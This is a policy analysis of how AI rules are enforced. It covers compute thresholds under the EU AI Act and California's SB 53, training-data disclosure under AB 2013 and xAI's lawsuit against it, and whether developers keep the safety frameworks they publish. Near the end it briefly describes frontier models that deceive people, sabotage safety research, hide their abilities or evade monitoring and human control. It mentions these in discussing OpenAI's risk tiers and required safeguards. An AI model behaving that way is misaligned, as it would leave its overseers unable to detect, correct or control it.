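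The provider may argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It must supply evidence, such as a forecast of how the model will score on standard tests, and meet the heavier duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined, and the Commission can classify the model anyway. The EU postponed many of the AI Act's other deadlines in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* points out that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

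The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the act. If a company counted computing power differently, its compliance could therefore be disputed, though the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation.

SB 53's definition gives no error margin. It covers a developer that has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so the law can apply from the first day of a run. A company that expects to finish at 9.5 × 10^25 has to decide for itself how sure it is that the run will stay below the threshold.

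### Compute reporting in the United States, 2023 to 2025

The federal government briefly required compute reporting. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told companies to report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23.

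The order also covered hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold as a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have had information about the largest projects from both the developer and the owner of the machines.

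These thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department had to turn the duty into a regular process. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, including on training they planned for the next six months. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Companies reported to the government, not the public, so outsiders have little evidence of how well they complied with the order. That reporting duty has ended. The three states now use the order's 10^26 figure, but none of them requires anyone to report the total.

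### How a developer could avoid a threshold

Salvador graded secret training as a "shallow" challenge. Miscounting compute is easier than training in secret, because everyone may know that a company trained a model but not how much compute it used.

A company might divide a project into several runs, or give parts of it to different subsidiaries, and claim that each part was below the threshold. The EU's rules deal with the simplest versions of this. Work that someone else does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and a provider that merges two models must add their compute together. The rules can only work if the Commission learns that the parts belong to one project.

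Other techniques let a developer build a strong model with less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that has already been trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a smaller model into a larger one
- letting a model use more compute when it answers

The EU's rule on existing weights should catch much of the reuse and expansion. The compute that a finished model uses to answer doesn't count. Developers also have commercial reasons to use these techniques, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. A training total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore not in itself evidence of evasion.

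The most disputed case is distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller "student" that keeps much of its ability. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, but counts the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that California may need to include the teacher's training. Otherwise a developer could use most of the compute on a model it never releases and sell a student that falls outside SB 53. The developer would still be covered because of the teacher, but on a literal reading it wouldn't owe a transparency report for the student.

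Counting the computing power used to train the teacher model also has a drawback, because a company that builds on someone else's published model may be unable to trace how that model was made, as the Lawfare article acknowledges. New York's attorney general will face the same problem under the RAISE Act.

Nvidia's response to US export controls is a well-documented case of a company staying just below a compute limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing and communication speed. Nvidia then released the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to be legal. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia had to publish the chip's specifications to sell it, so anyone could see what it had done, whereas a developer that stopped a training run just below a threshold would have no reason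 to announce it.

### What cloud providers could check

Many developers rent their chips, so another company has a record of them. Salvador suggests that cloud providers check customers' identities. They could also report unusually large orders. The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024, but had not finalized it a year later.

Such a record would supply most of the inputs to the hardware formula. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and their peak speed, but it may not know their utilisation or what the customer used them for. Suppose a customer rents H100 chips for a total of 5 million chip-hours. If it used them only for training, the training compute would be 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation but 1.07 × 10^25 at 60%, and the EU threshold lies between the two. If the customer spent half the time answering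 users' questions, both figures would halve.

The check would therefore be useful for detecting a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute, but not much help in settling a dispute over 20%. It would also miss developers that have their own data centres, as some of the largest developers do. A customer could split its orders between several cloud providers, and regulators would notice only if someone combined the providers' records.

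### Do compute thresholds lose their meaning?

If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Salvador cites, a fixed threshold will miss more and more models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

Some models may already be too small for it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns ESM3, a model of proteins trained with about 10^24 FLOP. It is a tenth of the size needed for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but the paper argues that the Commission could still classify it as posing one. Under the revoked American order, ESM3 would have been ten times above the threshold for biological models. (The EU would first have to accept that a model of proteins is general-purpose, which is debatable.)

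In European politics, the main complaint has instead been that the threshold catches too many models. As developers spend more on training, 10^25 FLOP no longer distinguishes the leaders. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't promised to revise the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.

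Both complaints can be right, because they assume different purposes for the threshold, and a single number can't serve both. If the aim is to regulate the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as those models grow. The AI Act's wording supports this, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to regulate any model that could help someone make a weapon.

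Defenders reply that compute is only a first filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours it because it is objective and can be used before a model is finished, provided regulators can revise the threshold quickly. *Beyond Training* accepts compute for identifying models worth examining, but not for governing what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which helped to shape SB 53, calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to change both the threshold and the measure it is based on.

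This is a good reply where a second filter exists, as it does in EU law. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is harmless. The Commission can classify a smaller model as risky, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. But it has been slow to use these powers. An internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, listed the criteria for classifying such models among the tasks the Commission had made less urgent.

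California has no second filter for models. Whether SB 53 covers a foundation model depends only on whether it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, not on how dangerous it is. The reply is therefore weaker for California, where only the legislature can change the first filter.

The choice of threshold was partly a judgement. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft set the lower threshold, at which a model counts as general-purpose, at 10^22 FLOP. The final version raised it tenfold. The Commission explained that the smaller models it had first used as examples came from universities and non-profit groups, which it didn't think the act should cover.

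### Applying the four tests

As of late 2026, it is clear whether the rules apply to a model if its training compute is well above or below a threshold, because no reasonable way of counting would change the result. Within about 30% of a threshold, it is unclear, more so in California than in the EU because California has published fewer rules for counting compute. A developer that wants to avoid the uncertainty can comply as if the rules applied.

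There is an accepted method for calculating the computing power used in the original training run. The arithmetic is no harder for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but the developer must have kept good records of work that different teams may have done months apart.

Sending the Commission a number takes almost no effort, but companies have an incentive to avoid reporting because a number above 10^25 brings the heavier duties. This incentive is probably strongest for a company with a single model near the threshold. A company with several much larger models already needs staff and procedures for those duties, so it would gain less by keeping one more model below the threshold.

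Outsiders can check the figure only if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. Anyone can repeat the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, but many companies keep these numbers secret. Even policy researchers have disagreed about who is covered. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside estimates that a few models had already passed it. Brookings must be wrong about the distance, since Llama 3.1 405B was within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024.

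Regulators can check reported compute somewhat better than the public can, because the Commission can demand information. But it would still be checking the company's arithmetic against the company's own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs.

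## Are filing and publication duties as simple as they look?

Registering with a regulator is simple. A company gives its name, address and a contact person, and may have to pay a fee. Publishing a description of a model's training data is harder than it looks. The company chose the data and only has to write down what it used, but the laws don't make clear how much detail is enough, and giving a lot of detail may help competitors or attract copyright lawsuits.

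### Registration

New York and Illinois won't collect statements of ownership until January 2027, but California's register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, gives some idea of what to expect. Brokers must register and pay an annual fee. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the state's privacy agency has taken action against brokers that did neither.

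Some companies therefore neglect even this duty. Once the agency knows about a company, it can easily prove neglect by checking the register. Finding the companies that should have registered is harder, but this should be less of a problem for AI, because few companies can afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

A statement of ownership is easy to file largely because it contains almost no information about the developer's models. The EU and California have separate duties that cover such information.

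### What developers must write about models and training data

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to produce two main documents. The first is technical documentation of the model's design, size, training process and data, which the provider gives to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give some information to companies that build products on the model. The second document is a public summary of the training content. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a separate law from SB 53, also requires a public summary.

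| | EU technical documentation | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | All general-purpose models | Generative AI systems available to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022 |
| Main contents | Design, size, training process, data, compute and energy use | Sources of data by type, and how the provider processed the data | Twelve topics about the datasets |
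| Who sees it | The AI Office, on request | Anyone | Anyone |
| Format | A list in the act; the Code of Practice offers a form | A compulsory template | No set format |

The EU's template is six pages long and has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and names the broad types of data it used, such as text or images. In the second, it describes its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the internet, user data, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and how it removed illegal content. The AI Act says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

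AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law blog's extract from a court order, reproduces the twelve topics developers must disclose. They include who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how many data points they contain, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also give the dates when it collected the data and first used it. The law has no threshold for compute or revenue, so it covers small companies that SB 53 does not.

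### The first summaries under the EU template

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary that providers had published by January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. A wider search found four from smaller organisations. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the template but didn't claim to be the legally required summary.

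They scored each document on up to 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each answer earned full, half or no credit, and important questions counted for more. This gave one score for transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and another for usefulness to people who might act on it.

| Model | Organisation | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
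| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The high scores show that an organisation can fill in the template well without a large legal department. Microsoft's document, by contrast, left out whole sections. Microsoft answered the question of whether it trained the model on public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

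A provider can get a high score without disclosing much. Bria says it trained only on licensed data. The template has relatively few questions about such data, and Blankvoort and colleagues didn't count inapplicable questions. They also had no access to the training data, so a well-written false answer could have scored well.

The largest developers whose summaries are missing may still be within the law, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many of the large providers had released updated models since August 2025, but a provider might argue that an update was still the same model, as the Commission's guidelines allow for some purposes. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. Companies also had less reason to hurry because no fines were possible before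 August 2026.

### Why a summary can contain so little

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published summaries of their training data under California's AB 2013. Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic's was the most detailed and the only one that tried to cover all the required topics. OpenAI's is short and names broad sources, such as public data, partners and users. Google published a single statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and Google said that its datasets may include it.

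The law's wording allows such answers. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after companies objected, and let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. California also provides no template. Mondaq advises companies that it is still unclear how much detail each topic needs.

Developers also have a financial reason to be vague. A company that admits to using copyrighted work gives the owners evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce AB 2013 through its general law on unfair competition, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. At that rate, it would take 600,000 violations to equal Anthropic's settlement. A court might count many violations from one inadequate summary,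 but a company could still reasonably decide that the penalties for a vague summary would cost less than a copyright lawsuit.

Even an honest and thorough summary may not answer a reader's question. An illustrator might want to know whether a developer trained its model on her drawings. A summary could tell her which dataset to look at and when the developer collected it, as Popular AI explained in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues say she would need "membership access", the ability to submit a particular work and learn whether it was in the training data. They know of no current policy that requires this. Someone checking whether the data represented society fairly would need all of it or a large random sample.

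Supporters of data summaries often compare them to food labels. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". It also mentions that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train image models, which the public learned only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. This is a good argument for access to data, but AB 2013 doesn't provide access, and no developer would list such material in a summary.

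The history of food labels is also less encouraging than the comparison suggests. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues use this record to argue that publishing information achieves little if nobody checks it. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because no comparable test can reliably establish what a model was trained on.

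### How open are developers overall?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture of what developers make public. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Twenty indicators cover training data, and others cover energy use, safety tests, how customers use the model, and the company's organisation chart. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six.

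The average was about 41 out of 100, but the companies differed enormously:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the best-known American developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, which would explain why they all rank in the middle.

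Companies were least open about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published more about their safety tests, but usually not enough for anyone else to repeat them.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell again. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies they hadn't scored before, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the most open companies.

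The index measures openness, not legal compliance. No law requires a developer to publish its organisation chart, and a provider that gives the AI Office excellent technical documentation in confidence earns no points. Scoring also ended before AB 2013 took effect. Mistral, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, scored near the bottom, but this doesn't show that it broke the code or the AI Act.

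### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a brief summary of its own. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, xAI said this summary revealed no trade secrets but argued that the law required more. California wouldn't promise not to take action against the company. The two sides therefore dispute both whether the law is valid and, at least potentially, whether xAI has complied with it.

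xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. xAI had made three arguments.

One claim was about trade secrets. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI says its choice of datasets is property that would lose its value once competitors knew about it. The National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company hadn't said that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data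 in a distinctive way.

xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. It said California wanted to influence what its chatbot, Grok, says by exposing supposed biases in the data. Bernal noted that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers to choose between products, and governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this argument, but an injunction requires a likelihood.

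xAI argued that AB 2013 is so vague that nobody can tell what it demands. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve topics isn't exhaustive. Bernal answered that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and that a list can give fair warning without being complete. He left some questions open, including whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing.

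California's defence also has a weakness, because more general summaries are less likely to reveal a trade secret but less helpful to a consumer choosing a model. Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could use the information, but he said evidence later in the case might show that general summaries have limited value. OpenAI's and Google's published summaries could be part of that evidence.

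xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own case to wait for the result. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must still comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The appeal is only about the injunction, so xAI could lose it and still win the case.

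### What the appeal could mean for other disclosure laws

American courts decide how closely to examine a law before they decide whether it is constitutional. This choice, known as the standard of review, often settles the outcome.

| Standard | What the state must show | Who supports it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it | xAI |
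| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| Relaxed review | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, and isn't unjustified or too burdensome | California and its supporters |

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also require companies to publish information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for strict scrutiny would put all these laws at risk. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a better chance of delaying a law in court. Decisions based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws, because they would depend more on the details of AB 2013. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief supporting the relaxed standard, which argues that accurate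 information about commercial products helps the public make informed decisions.

The fear has some basis. The Ninth Circuit has already applied strict scrutiny to part of another California law, which made social media companies report how they handled certain categories of content. According to Midpage, a legal database, the court did not consider these reports commercial speech. A list of datasets seems easier to defend, since it consists of facts about a product. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires may fall in between, because they contain a company's opinions about risks that experts dispute.

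A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there might find it persuasive. Bernal also distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government, so confidential filing requirements might survive a decision that struck down publication requirements.

### Applying the four tests to filing and publication

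As of late 2026, the duties compare as follows:

| | State registration | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger clear? | Yes, unless the developer is near a threshold | Yes for a new model, less so for an update | Mostly, but disputed for systems that include another company's model |
| Is there an accepted method? | Yes, a form | Yes, a template, though the right level of detail is uncertain | Only partly, because there is no template |
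| How strong is the incentive to avoid it? | Weak | Strong | Strong, with smaller penalties |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, if the register is public | They can check that it exists and is complete, but not that it is true | The same |

The EU's technical documentation duty is somewhere between registration and the public summaries in difficulty. The documentation is more technical than the summaries, but a provider risks less by giving a trade secret to a regulator than by publishing it. The public can't check whether the documentation exists.

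Under AB 2013, a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model can count as a developer, and it may have no way to find out what data the original developer used. Mondaq describes a similar problem with open-source datasets, whose origins are often undocumented, and says it is unclear whether the law requires a company to investigate those origins. These companies may be unable to write an accurate summary even if they want to.

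Outsiders can't check the summaries by questioning the model. A model may have trained on a book without being able to repeat it, and researchers have made models produce passages word for word that were not in their training data. Shen and colleagues suggest more research on "canaries", which are unique phrases that an author hides in a work before publishing it. If a model later recognised the phrase, the author would have good evidence that the model's developer had used the work. But a developer could try to filter out such phrases, and the method can't help with works published without them.

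## Do developers follow the safety frameworks they must publish?

Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks. As of December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have ruled that a developer had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of doing so with several models, and OpenAI denies it. Researchers have learned more about what companies promise in their frameworks, and how those promises change, than about whether the companies keep them.

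### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it writes and not to mislead anyone about whether it does. If the developer chooses to publish a sentence like "we test every model before release" in its framework, it then has a legal duty to do that testing.

How much of a duty depends on the wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and describes as its framework for SB 53, contains both firm and loose promises:

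| What OpenAI promises | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| To publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Missing the deadline |
| Not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" without adding safeguards | Releasing a model that OpenAI itself had judged too risky |
| To estimate risks in tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Hard to say, since OpenAI decides what is appropriate |
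| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Almost nothing |

SB 53 could reward vague promises as well as modest ones. A company that promised to get an outside expert's approval before every release would break the law if it failed to do so once, but a company that said only that it "may" ask experts would never have to ask them.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* argues that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", and rates it poorly on accountability because it doesn't require independent audits. The "disclosure of intentions" description is a little unfair, since the law also requires developers to carry out those intentions, but it is close to the truth when a framework is loosely worded.

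### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores (one per company for each criterion), along with the passages and reasoning behind each score.

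The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that their peers have already made.

| Area | What a framework should contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
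|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who makes decisions, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | Safeguards, and how the company monitors whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | How the company finds known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, where immature science is the least plausible excuse. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving an internal audit, although banks and airlines already know how to run one.

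Some of the other low scores reflect weaknesses that could make a framework hard to enforce. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" even for important decisions like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but conclude that the vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

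The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company with a poor framework might still be careful in practice. The researchers looked for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a member of their team, and another group might have chosen a different standard. A low score doesn't mean that a company broke SB 53, because the law doesn't require a framework to match the practices of a nuclear power station.

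### How a developer may change its framework

A developer can change a promise it finds too strict rather than break it. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission, and the new framework can be weaker than the old one. On a literal reading, a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. Until then, anyone checking the model against the published framework would be using an outdated version.

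The EU's Code of Practice requires somewhat more. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted 86 material changes. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It explained at length why it had loosened unilateral commitments, but it described many of the changes only by type. It did not mention removing a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or moving its commitments on security audits to another document.

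This appears to be lawful. SB 53 requires a justification but not a list of changes, and Anthropic gave its reasons. The rewrite may not have counted as an amendment under SB 53, because Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose clause on updates follows the statute almost word for word. If that document is Anthropic's legal framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy may still be a voluntary pledge.

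OpenAI similarly keeps an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. A company with two documents can make its more ambitious promises only in the voluntary one, and readers may not notice that the company promises less in the legally required one.

### How much changes without notice

Anthropic's rewrite was one of twelve revisions that Zhu examined. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company.

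Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was "announced" if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account named the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it, and "silent" if the account didn't identify it at all. This gives a strict and a lenient measure:

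strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was 30% (118 of 392).

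Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 cases (75%). They were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, readers would have missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, originally set a threshold for a model that accelerated AI research to about twice the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

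The lenient figure is more reliable than the strict one because the coders disagreed mostly about the line between announced and partially announced changes, which affects only the strict rate. Counting by section of a document instead of by commitment also reduces the strict rate to 49%. Versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, did much of the coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. These figures don't show that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may just think in broad themes.

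SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions clearer so far. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for five completed afterwards, though these are too few for a firm conclusion. Zhu recommends making developers list every material change and its direction. Publishing a marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. Anthropic did so for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. For the move from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two.

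xAI's record is harder to reconcile with the law. The company published no account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 that contained 44 material changes. SB 53's duty to justify material modifications was by then in force. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may use a different document as its legal framework, but this is the sort of gap that a regulator could easily ask about.

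### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and therefore broke SB 53.

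OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It said they apply only when a model has high cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point, but said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

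This defence works only if OpenAI is right about both the wording and the model. After reading the relevant documents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". To assess the model, OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and it acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

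The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before it released the model. OpenAI could easily have done this under SB 53 by amending the framework. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to amend. But if the report changed the rule, OpenAI arguably had to publish a revised framework and a justification instead of relying on a passage in the report.

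Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. SB 53 also bans misleading claims about compliance but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI's statement could be wrong without breaking that ban. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

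### The allegation about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers for it:

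| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade many methods of detection |
| 3 | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control |

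Outsiders could therefore learn from a published tier whether OpenAI thinks a model could evade its monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in any category when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards had a section for any of the four categories.

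OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular laws. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework can't fill that gap because it contains no assessment of loss of control.

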